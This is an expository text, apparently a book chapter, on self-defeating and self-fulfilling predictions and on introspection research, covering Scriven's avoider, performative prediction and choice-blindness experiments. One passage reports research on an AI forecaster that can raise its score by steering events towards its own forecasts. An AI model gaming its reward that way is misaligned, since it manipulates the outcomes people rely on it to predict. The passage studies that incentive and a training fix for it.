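In the previous section, analysts kept their forecasts to themselves. A canteen user who always does the opposite of what they are told they will do makes every forecast announced to them false, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what this implies for prediction in general. Economists have worked out when a public forecast can allow for its own effects, and experimenters have told people what they are predicted to choose to see whether they choose something else.

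### Scriven's argument

It is no surprise that announcing a forecast can spoil it. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, made a stronger claim. Some choices defeat even a forecast that the predictor keeps secret, because the person choosing can work out what the predictor would conclude. Later writers call this person the avoider. The argument needs three conditions:

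- The avoider can take any of at least two options, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to the avoider than the difference between the best and worst options. If the canteen user values cake at 1.39 more than salad, proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than 1.39.
- The avoider knows all the information that the predictor is using, and has time to work out what follows from it.

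Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will take cake. The avoider has the same information, reaches the same conclusion and takes salad instead. The conclusion was false, which contradicts the supposition. So the information either implies something false about the choice or implies nothing about it.

With two dishes, an avoider could also toss a coin, which would surprise the predictor half the time. Copying the predictor's reasoning, if it worked, would surprise the predictor every time. If a surprise is worth u and there are n options, the gain over choosing at random is u/n, so it shrinks with more options.

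Scriven considered the objection that people could not defy a prediction if the predictor knew everything about them. He replied with an experiment in which a predictor announces whether Scriven will turn left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. The predictor may only be guessing, but each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten guesses, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one forecast that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

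### How much each side has to calculate

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, agree that the predictor gains nothing by reversing a forecast, because the avoider can work out the reversal too and will contradict whatever the predictor finally settles on. Their objection concerns how much each side has to calculate. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider has to work out what the predictor will conclude.

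Suppose a predictor and an avoider each need 10% more computing steps than the other has. A predictor with 110 steps can finish against an avoider with 100, who runs out of steps before discovering the forecast. An avoider with 121 steps can finish against that predictor. They can never both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

Scriven's argument requires that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, we learn only that this predictor was too slow. If the avoider runs out of time, the forecast can come true. Lewis and Richardson call this requirement the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. Without it, for every predictor there could be an avoider who outcalculates them, but for every avoider there could also be a predictor who does the same. Scriven would then lack the avoider he needed, one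 whom no predictor could beat.

Giving the avoider unlimited time does not rescue the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and the avoider never acts.

This is a good reply to Scriven's claim about secret forecasts. It does not help a predictor who has to announce the forecast, because the avoider then has nothing to calculate.

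### Predictors inside the world

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, restates the puzzle with a box that has a red light and a green light. The box takes a forecast of its own next flash as input, then flashes the other colour. Anyone who knows a little electronics could build one. Suppose the world is *deterministic*, so that its complete state at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the complete state and the laws and could therefore foresee everything. It should be able to forecast the flash, but any forecast it feeds into the box will be wrong.

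Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with stressing that a forecast is itself a physical event. Let F be the colour that the predictor feeds into the box and A the colour that the box shows. In a deterministic world, earlier events fix both F and A. A forecast succeeds only if F = A, and the fact that both are fixed doesn't guarantee that they are equal. The box is wired so that they always differ. An observer outside the world, whose forecast never reaches the box, could calculate both colours and forecast A correctly.

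Dorst objects that this does not yet explain why a perfect predictor inside the world is impossible. Ismael argues that it is impossible because nobody inside the world could know enough. A list of past events, however long, determines the next flash only if nothing outside the list can interfere, and nobody inside the world could establish that. Relativity makes the problem worse, because influences that will reach the box before it flashes may not have reached the predictor yet.

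But ignorance of distant events matters little for a box on a table, since an engineer who knew the input could forecast its flash almost perfectly. Ismael's account of interference fits this case better. The known facts affect the flash only through the forecast. The predictor must therefore know which colour they will announce before they can say which colour the box will show, and as soon as they know, they have a reason to change the announcement. In a simpler example from Ismael, someone asks a predictor whether the answer it is about to display is "no", and neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. If the question is whether the answer will be "yes", either reply is correct.

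Dorst also reports that Gijsbers (2021) sees a solution in the parallel with Alan Turing's *halting problem*. Turing asked whether one program could determine, for any program and input, whether that program would eventually stop. Suppose such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the output is "it stops" and stops if the output is "it runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

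The contrary program does one definite thing, and a different checker, whose output the program does not use, may predict it correctly. Similarly, the box with two lights is simple and orderly, but it shows that no predictor can be right about everything if it has to announce its answers.

### Free will and secret forecasts

The box can defeat announced forecasts although it has no wishes, so this ability is not evidence of free will. A correct forecast is not evidence against free will either, since a parent who reliably collects their child from school is not acting under compulsion. Scriven drew a narrower conclusion about determinism. He argued that something causes the avoider's choice and that an investigator could explain it exactly afterwards, even if nobody could have forecast it.

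The argument also does not rule out correct forecasts that the avoider cannot discover. A cashier who overhears a colleague telling the canteen user "You'll have cake" can write "salad" in a notebook and be right every time. To defeat the cashier as well, the canteen user would have to find out or reproduce what is in the notebook. Even then, someone choosing between two dishes cannot contradict both a forecaster who says "cake" and another who says "salad". Scriven notes that an avoider with n options can defeat at most n − 1 forecasters.

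In practice it is hard to use a forecast without revealing it. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses to insure them against collisions. The driver infers that the agent expects an accident, and may therefore drive more carefully.

### Public forecasts that come true

A forecaster can sometimes allow in advance for how people will react to a published forecast. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954, and the economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed it for social forecasts more generally in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

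Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster publicly forecasts for a candidate, and v(p) the share that the candidate gets once voters have heard the forecast. The forecast is *self-consistent* if v(p) = p. At least one such forecast exists if v is continuous, meaning that the vote never jumps in response to a tiny change in the forecast. A vote share cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the difference v(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Because v is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

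Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that

v(p) = 0.6 − 0.3(p − 0.5).

Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is v(p) = 0.75 − 0.3p after a pollster announces a forecast of p. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate will get 57%. The announced forecast will be right if v(p) = p, which gives p = 0.75/1.3, or about 57.7%.

Scriven replied that voters may respond abruptly. A likely place for a jump is 50%, where the forecast changes from one winner to the other. The table compares the gradual response with three abrupt ones.

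| Voters' response | Vote after the forecast | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of support | 0.6 − 0.3(p − 0.5) | 57.7% |
| Large switch away from the expected winner | 55% if p is at most 50%, otherwise 45% | none |
| Small switch away from the expected winner | 60% if p is at most 50%, otherwise 57% | 57% |
| Switch towards the expected winner | 45% if p is at most 50%, otherwise 55% | 45% and 55% |

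In the second row, a candidate will lose if the pollster predicts a win and win if the pollster predicts a loss. The third row shows that the pollster can still be right despite a jump if too few people switch to overturn the lead. In the last row, either forecast can be right, and the pollster's choice between them decides the election.

Even if each voter switches abruptly, the total vote in a large electorate can respond almost smoothly to a forecast, provided that some voters desert the leader when the forecast puts the leader at 52% and others at 55% or 60%. Votes still come in whole numbers, so the best forecast may be off by a tiny fraction.

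A single avoider's response can change abruptly because it isn't averaged with other people's. Scriven claimed that an avoider can also defeat forecasts of how often they will do something. If told that they will take cake r% of the time, they take it (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule is continuous, so at least one forecast must come true, and here it is 50%. To defeat every forecast, the avoider needs an abrupt exception, such as always taking cake when told "50%".

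Scriven also pointed out that Simon's pollster knows two things the voters do not: how they would have voted without the forecast and how they respond to one. One rich opponent could discover both and spoil the result. Later economists disagreed about how often correct public forecasts exist. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one exists in most cases where forecasts tend to defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, argued that a statistically correct forecast of a market may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

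### When people adapt to the model

Robert Lucas raised a related problem for economic policy in 1976. Governments were forecasting the effects of new policies from past statistical relationships. Lucas argued that those relationships may not hold under a new policy, because people change their decisions when they expect the government to act differently. Suppose the canteen halves the price of leftover cake on a few random afternoons and sells twice as much of it. If it did this every afternoon, regular customers would learn to wait, and it would sell less cake at lunch.

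In the *Lucas critique*, people respond to the policy rather than to a forecast about themselves, so keeping the forecast secret does not solve the problem. Many economists therefore modelled the aims behind people's choices, which they hoped would stay the same when the policy changed. They then had to use behaviour to tell people's aims from their mistakes, which raised the difficulties described in the previous section.

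A forecaster who does not know how people will respond can learn by trial and error, publishing each observed result as the next forecast. In the gradual case above, a pollster who starts at 60% then announces 57%, 57.9% and 57.6%, approaching the self-consistent figure. Each error is 0.3 times the size of the one before. If voters responded five times as strongly, the self-consistent forecast would be 54%, but the same procedure would give 60%, 45%, 67.5% and 33.8%, each further from 54% than the last.

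Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalised this problem in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. Their theory covers machine-learning models whose use changes the data that they predict. A bank's credit score, for example, gives applicants a reason to change whatever the score measures. The bank can retrain the model on the new data, but applicants may then change their behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if

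ε < m/L.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The number m measures how steeply the model's average error rises on either side of the best fit, and L limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. For a forecast that minimises squared error, m and L are equal, so convergence requires ε to be less than 1. ε is 0.3 in the pollster's gradual case and 1.5 in the stronger one.

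A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one. Suppose the pollster is scored on the squared difference between p and each person's vote, counted as 1 for the candidate and 0 otherwise. In the gradual case, announcing 57.7% gives an average squared error of 0.2441. The pollster can get a better score by announcing 56.25%, even though they know that figure will be wrong. This raises the candidate's vote to 58.1%, which makes individual votes slightly easier to predict and reduces the error to 0.2438.

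In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider the same incentive for an AI system that is scored on its forecasts and can influence events by making them. A system that learns to maximise its score has a reason to exploit that influence. Training that treats the influence as fixed instead leads to self-consistent forecasts.

Others have since extended the theory of performative prediction. Gavin Brown and colleagues (2022) let people's behaviour depend on earlier models as well as the current one, which is more realistic when borrowers need years to change their finances. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2022) defined *performative power*, a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its choice of predictions.

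### Do people defy forecasts of their own choices?

Scriven's avoider cares more about surprising the predictor than about anything else at stake. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, which suggests that people will defy a forecast when they lose nothing by it. Participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters said that they had predicted the remaining choices, and described the predictions' accuracy as low, medium or high. They were deceiving the participants about both the predictions and the accuracy. Participants who heard "medium" or "high" went against the predictions more often than those who heard "low". Everyone received the same pay whatever they chose, so even a slight wish to be unpredictable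 could have determined their choices.

Gorny and colleagues recruited 754 people in the US and UK for an online dictator game, in which each person decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to an anonymous partner. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each participant's age, gender, education and similar facts to forecast whether they would give 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100%. Some participants received no forecast, and others saw theirs just before deciding. For the rest, an earlier participant with experience of AI tools had chosen whether to show them the forecast.

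The forecasts were right for about 61% of participants. The experimenters told everyone that the model was 85% better than random guessing, which is correct for random guessing among three ranges. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been right more often on those data. People may react more strongly to a model that predicts their decisions well.

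The experiment mainly tested whether receiving a forecast would make people give amounts outside the predicted range. Gifts fell below that range by an average of 2.9 percentage points among people who received no forecast and 4.3 points among those who received one directly from the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that people left the range to prove the model wrong.

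The AI's forecast reduced average giving from 35.8% of the money to 31.5%. Among the 460 people whose gifts fell within the range forecast for them, those who saw the forecast gave 5.4 percentage points less than those who did not. They still made the forecast come true, so they were not defying it in Scriven's sense. The comparison among these 460 people is also weak, because it selects them by how much they gave, which the forecast could have influenced.

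Seeing a forecast cannot be the only reason gifts fell, because participants gave the least, about 29%, when the earlier participant had decided not to show them the forecast. Gorny and colleagues suggest that these participants were responding unkindly to an unkind decision, although their partner in the game had played no part in it.

Some people may dislike forecasts more than others do. *Reactance* is the psychological term for the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened, and Gorny and colleagues measured the general tendency towards it with an 11-item questionnaire. Among the 346 people who scored above the median, the AI's forecast moved gifts 3.6 percentage points further below the range. It had no significant effect on the others. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs replication.

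It also leaves open the simpler explanation that people wanted to keep more money, because defying the forecast usually meant giving less. Someone who resents being told that they will give between 51 and 100 points can give 20 and keep the rest. A better test would be whether people told "between 0 and 50" give more than 50 to prove the model wrong, but too few people received that forecast to analyse them separately.

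### People who behave as the forecast says

Bauer and Gill (2023) found in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that people moved towards forecasts of their behaviour. In their experiment, an investor could keep 10 units of money or give them all to a borrower. The experimenters tripled any investment to 30 units, and the borrower then chose how much to repay. A model predicted whether each borrower would repay more than 10. All 566 participants played as borrowers. In the conditions with a forecast, they said how much they would repay under each of the two possible forecasts before learning which one they had received.

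Borrowers in the condition without a forecast repaid 12.2 units on average. In the main condition, borrowers knew that the investor had seen the model's forecast and had invested anyway. They repaid 13.5 units when the forecast was favourable and 9.1 when it was unfavourable. Each borrower answered under both forecasts, and on average their repayments made each forecast true, much as in the last row of the table of voters.

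Other borrowers knew that the investor had not seen the forecast. They repaid 13.2 units after a favourable forecast, nearly the same as before, but 10.5 after an unfavourable one. So an unfavourable forecast had more effect when the investor knew about it. Borrowers believed that the investor expected 12.6 units back when there was no forecast, but only 5.8 when the investor had seen an unfavourable forecast and invested anyway.

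Bauer and Gill think that the forecast gave borrowers a starting point for judging what was normal, and that an investor who ignored a bad forecast gave them an excuse to believe a small repayment was acceptable. When the investor had ignored a bad forecast, the self-fulfilling effect appeared only if the forecast came from an algorithm rather than from human experts.

The effect was largest when the forecast misjudged the borrower. Generous borrowers repaid 9.5 units if they received an unfavourable forecast and 13.7 if they received none. Less generous borrowers repaid 12.5 if they received a favourable forecast and 9.4 if they received none. An audit that compared forecasts with repayments would have missed some of the model's errors, because borrowers had acted in line with the mistaken forecasts. Bauer and Gill identified generous borrowers from a self-report about returning favours,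 which correctly classified 63% of the borrowers who received no forecast.

The design may have exaggerated the effect. Asking people what they would do under one forecast and then under the other draws attention to the difference and may suggest that their answers should differ. The borrowers had a financial reason to answer truthfully, but this would not remove the suggestion.

### Forecasts that people have not seen

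People may also change their behaviour because they believe a forecast exists, even if they do not know what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people in March 2026, using a version of *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The participant then chooses between B alone and both boxes. The contents cannot change by then, so taking both always yields $1 more than taking B alone.

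People who nevertheless take only B may be treating their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, in contrast to causal reasoning, which considers only what the choice can cause. If the AI is right with probability q, a person who reasons evidentially expects 3q dollars from taking B alone and 4 − 3q from taking both, and so prefers B alone only if q is greater than two-thirds.

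In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second study, with 601 people, the shares were 42–45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. Across the two studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of taking only B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The AI was not predicting anything, so taking only B cost people $1 each time. This reduced average earnings by 11% if the AI always "predicted" B alone and by 43% if it always "predicted" both.

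Evidential reasoning does not fully explain these choices. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, below the two-thirds needed for B alone to have the higher expected payoff. At 62%, an evidential reasoner would expect $1.86 from B alone and $2.14 from both. People who took only B also gave estimates similar to those of people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that a person must also expect to act as they had planned, so that the plan, the prediction and the act match. Risk tolerance may have contributed, since more risk-tolerant people chose B alone more often. Beliefs about free will made no detectable difference.

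People also deferred to predictions by human experts. In a third study, 303 people considered similar choices in everyday situations, such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of B alone in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had.

The fourth study had 201 people play five rounds and see the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted B alone for some of them and both boxes for the others. In the second group, the share who took only B fell to 31% by the last round, still twice the share under the random process in the earlier study. Across both groups, the predictions became more accurate over the five rounds, rising from 51% to 59%, although they never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A more ordinary explanation is that people in the second group found Box B empty every time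 and so learned to take the dollar in Box A.

### Comparing defiance with conformity

People in these experiments conformed to forecasts more than they defied them, but a forecast meant something different in each experiment. A borrower who learned of a forecast also learned something about what the investor might expect. In the Newcomb game, the prediction determined the contents of Box B. The people choosing between card designs gained nothing from agreeing with the forecast, and they defied it most clearly. Conformity may therefore depend more on what people learn about their situation from a forecast than on their attitude to prediction.

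Defiance and conformity can also occur together and cancel out. Some voters move towards the party that leads in the polls, and others towards the one that trails. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the first reaction to mental shortcuts and the second to concern for fairness in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. If 3% of voters moved each way, each party's total would stay the same even though 6% had changed their votes. The pollster could publish an accurate forecast without noticing that it had affected anyone.

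The same pattern could be present in the dictator game, since Gorny and colleagues compared groups of people who each made one decision. Some participants may have avoided the forecast range while others moved into it, which would leave the average almost unchanged. To find out, experimenters would have to observe each person over many choices, announcing the forecast for a random half of those choices and secretly recording it for the rest.

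## Experiments that test stated reasons against known causes

A listener usually cannot check someone's explanation of a choice without independent knowledge of its cause, but an experimenter who controls one of the causes can. Suppose a canteen displays cake to a random half of its customers, and that half takes it far more often than the rest. The experimenter then asks the customers who saw the display and took cake why they took it. If they praise the icing and deny that the display affected them, they have missed a cause that the experimenter knows influenced the group's choices.

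In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected earlier experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. They argued that when people say what influenced them, they are inferring it from what would plausibly influence anyone.

### Causes that people left out

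In the most famous example, 52 passers-by at what looked like a consumer survey said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. The experimenters found the effect by accident, in a project that had failed to influence people through the smell of the clothes.

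In a 1931 experiment on problem-solving, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to find several ways of tying them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. They said afterwards that it had just dawned on them, and one psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

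Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants said that the moving cord had helped. Even their reports are doubtful. Some people saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other trials had shown to be useless, before they saw the moving cord. All of them said the twirled weight had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

In a 1966 study by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a placebo after hearing that it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. These are the usual effects of a shock, so the experimenters expected people to blame the pill for them and tolerate more. The pill group accepted four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. An interviewer then asked the pill group why they had taken so much. A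 typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a teenager and got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the experimenters' theory, the others typically found it interesting and thought it was probably true of other people.

The placebo interviews are weaker evidence than the stocking experiment. Participants' beliefs about the pill changed their behaviour, but the experimenters only inferred the reasoning that connected the two, so participants who denied reasoning that way may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson reply that, whatever the process was, something about the pill made the difference, and participants did not mention the pill at all.

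The word-pair study used a cause that people could easily put into words. After memorising a list of word pairs, 81 students named an example from each of several categories, such as detergents. The experimenters expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

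When the experimenters asked about the word pairs specifically, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each of the eight words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pair had influenced. The results ranged from 0%, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many people reported one as had probably experienced it.

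People also named causes that had little or no effect. In one study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the extract more powerful. In another study, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. The cold manner made most of the students who saw it find the accent irritating, but they said the accent had made them like the teacher less.

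Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not give an error rate for everyday life. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant did influence people.

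### Outsiders who give the same answers

A wrong explanation could still come from introspection, if introspection is unreliable. To find out where explanations come from, researchers need an observer control, a comparison group of outsiders who only hear the experiment described. Bibb Latané and John Darley had used one in their experiments on helping. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. Participants persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them. The outsiders made the same mistake and predicted that other people's presence would make no difference.

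Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed a fuller test. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked that person.

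For each quality, Nisbett and Bellows compared the average influence readers reported, the average influence observers predicted, and the actual effect. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
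| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers were about as accurate as the readers. Their predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects on judgments of intelligence, but they did roughly as badly as the readers on the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had consulted the same general beliefs about what influences people. Those beliefs are right about intelligence because people learn that a good academic record should count and spilled coffee should not.

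This theory explains accurate reports as well as inaccurate ones. A driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is probably right, but a passenger who gives the same reason for the driver's stop is probably right too. Nisbett and Wilson also imagine someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. That person may have asked why people enjoy parties, and then checked that their six worst enemies were not there. The check uses private knowledge, but it does not involve observing what caused the enjoyment.

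### What one participant could have noticed

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that participants may be unable to notice an effect that appears only as a difference between groups. A student who learned "ocean–moon" and said "Tide" cannot find out what they would have said without learning the pair. The experimenters can estimate the effect only because they can compare two groups.

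In the word-pair experiment, about 20 of every 100 students who learned a pair gave the expected answer, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. If learning the pair never put anyone off that answer, a student who says "Tide" and denies that the pair made a difference has an even chance of being right. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the causes they manipulated may often have been necessary without being sufficient, in which case participants could be right that something else mattered more.

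Averages can also hide self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less. Every reader might correctly report the effect on them, but the average effect and the average report would both be zero. An analyst with only the averages could not tell these readers from people who were guessing. Smith and Miller reanalysed the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether people have such access and instead study the conditions under which they do.

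### Whether the question was the right one

Ben Newell and David Shanks raised another objection in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They argued that the interviewer in the stocking study asked about the wrong thing, because position may have affected the choice only through the order in which people examined the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may hold off on choosing early items in favour of later ones.

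Suppose a shopper works from left to right, compares each pair with the best so far, and switches unless the new pair seems worse. If all four pairs are identical, the shopper will tend to choose the last one. At each step they think only about quality, so they are right to say that position played no part in their thinking. An experimenter could test this explanation by making half the shoppers start from the right. If viewing order matters, those shoppers should favour the pair on the far left.

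This reply does not make every answer correct. A shopper who praised the finer knit of the chosen pair of stockings named a difference that did not exist, even if they sincerely believed they had seen it. That belief may still have been part of how they decided.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a December 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy*, draws a more general distinction between the process of deciding and the psychological causes of that process, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. A shopper who explains a finished choice to an interviewer may well be doing one of these. The distinction defends introspection against the stocking study, but it also limits what introspection is good for, because somebody who asks "Why did you take the cake?" usually wants to know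 the cause, which on this view introspection doesn't provide.

### What matching answers prove

Nisbett and Wilson inferred from the readers' and observers' matching answers that the two groups had used the same method. The inference is weakest where both groups were right. Readers could have introspected correctly about their ratings of intelligence while observers reached the same answers from general beliefs, just as two pupils may work out in different ways that 7 × 8 is 56. Matching errors are better evidence of a common source. If both pupils write 54, they may have copied from the same faulty table.

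Readers and observers could also give similar answers because the study prompts them to, rather than because they share a theory about people. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, point to *demand characteristics*, the cues in a study that suggest to participants what the researcher expects. Asking whether a messy crib made a story more moving may itself suggest that it did, and readers and observers are asked the same question. Adair and Spinner therefore argue that the similarity between the two groups' answers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their mental processes.

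The correlations are also very imprecise, because each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact in the file. For the correlation of 0.14 between reported and actual effects on sympathy, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.91. The averages therefore cannot establish Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the readers' accuracy was nil.

They then proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' guesses. This sensibly guards against mistaking a lucky theory for introspection. But the test cannot show introspection when observers already guess almost perfectly, as they did about intelligence. A better comparison needs causes that vary between individuals in ways outsiders cannot guess, so later researchers have fitted choice models to each person and compared the results with observers' guesses.

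### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study could not identify which shoppers had been influenced by position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

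Dropping two people who had seen through a clumsily performed trick left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at once, and interviews afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. Even when participants had unlimited time and the faces were clearly different, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps on the spot. Of the participants who noticed no swaps, 84% believed they would notice one if somebody tried it.

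Three raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so they cannot have been describing what caused the choice. In a few other cases, participants gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Many explanations would have fitted either face.

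Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result: people may confabulate about their real choices too, since they explain choices they never made just as fluently. But explanations that sound alike may have different origins. A person holding the wrong photograph may look at it and mention something attractive they see, while a person holding the right one remembers what they liked. The raters could have told these cases apart only if explanations from memory sounded different from explanations based on looking at the photograph.

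The effect also occurs when people choose things other than faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) extends the idea to eyewitnesses who identify a suspect, and other researchers have since swapped the choices of people who rate AI answers.

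Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral attitudes in *Lifting the veil of morality* (2012). Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of each participant's answers before discussing them with the participant. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

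Nisbett and Wilson had described a similar result that needed no trick. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools racially. A week or two later, each student joined a discussion in which a well-prepared confederate argued against the student's view. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. They then misremembered having opposed it all along, although they knew that the experimenters would check their original answers. Control students, who had no such discussion, remembered their opinions accurately.

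So people can lose track of an attitude and defend the one that replaced it. But in both studies, some participants may have sincerely held the new view by the time they argued for it. If so, they were accurately reporting what they now found convincing, and were wrong only about what they had thought before.

### Guided interviews and doubtful experimenters

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick but had an expert interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected the swap in 80% of cases with this help. The rate without it was 33%, according to Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware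 of it through specific mental acts. The interview may instead have made people attend more closely to the faces or the procedure. Under either explanation, detecting the swap shows that someone remembers which face they chose, but not that they know why they chose it.

Marchant and colleagues asked whether people say nothing about swaps because they trust the experimenter. They ran three experiments on a computer or online, with 77, 41 and 442 participants. On three of 15 trials, the program returned the face the participant had rejected. Participants then selected a reason from a list that also had a button for saying they had chosen the other face.

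In the first experiment, a fake Windows error interrupted the session between the first and second swaps. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed it, either confidently or with obvious incompetence. In the second experiment, the same actor posed as another participant in the waiting room before the session and either praised or criticised the laboratory. The table shows how many participants reported each swap.

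| Experiment and condition | First swap | Second swap | Third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, competent | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| 1, incompetent | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| 1, no error | 13% | 13% | 29% |
| 2, competent | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| 2, incompetent | 25% | 20% | 15% |

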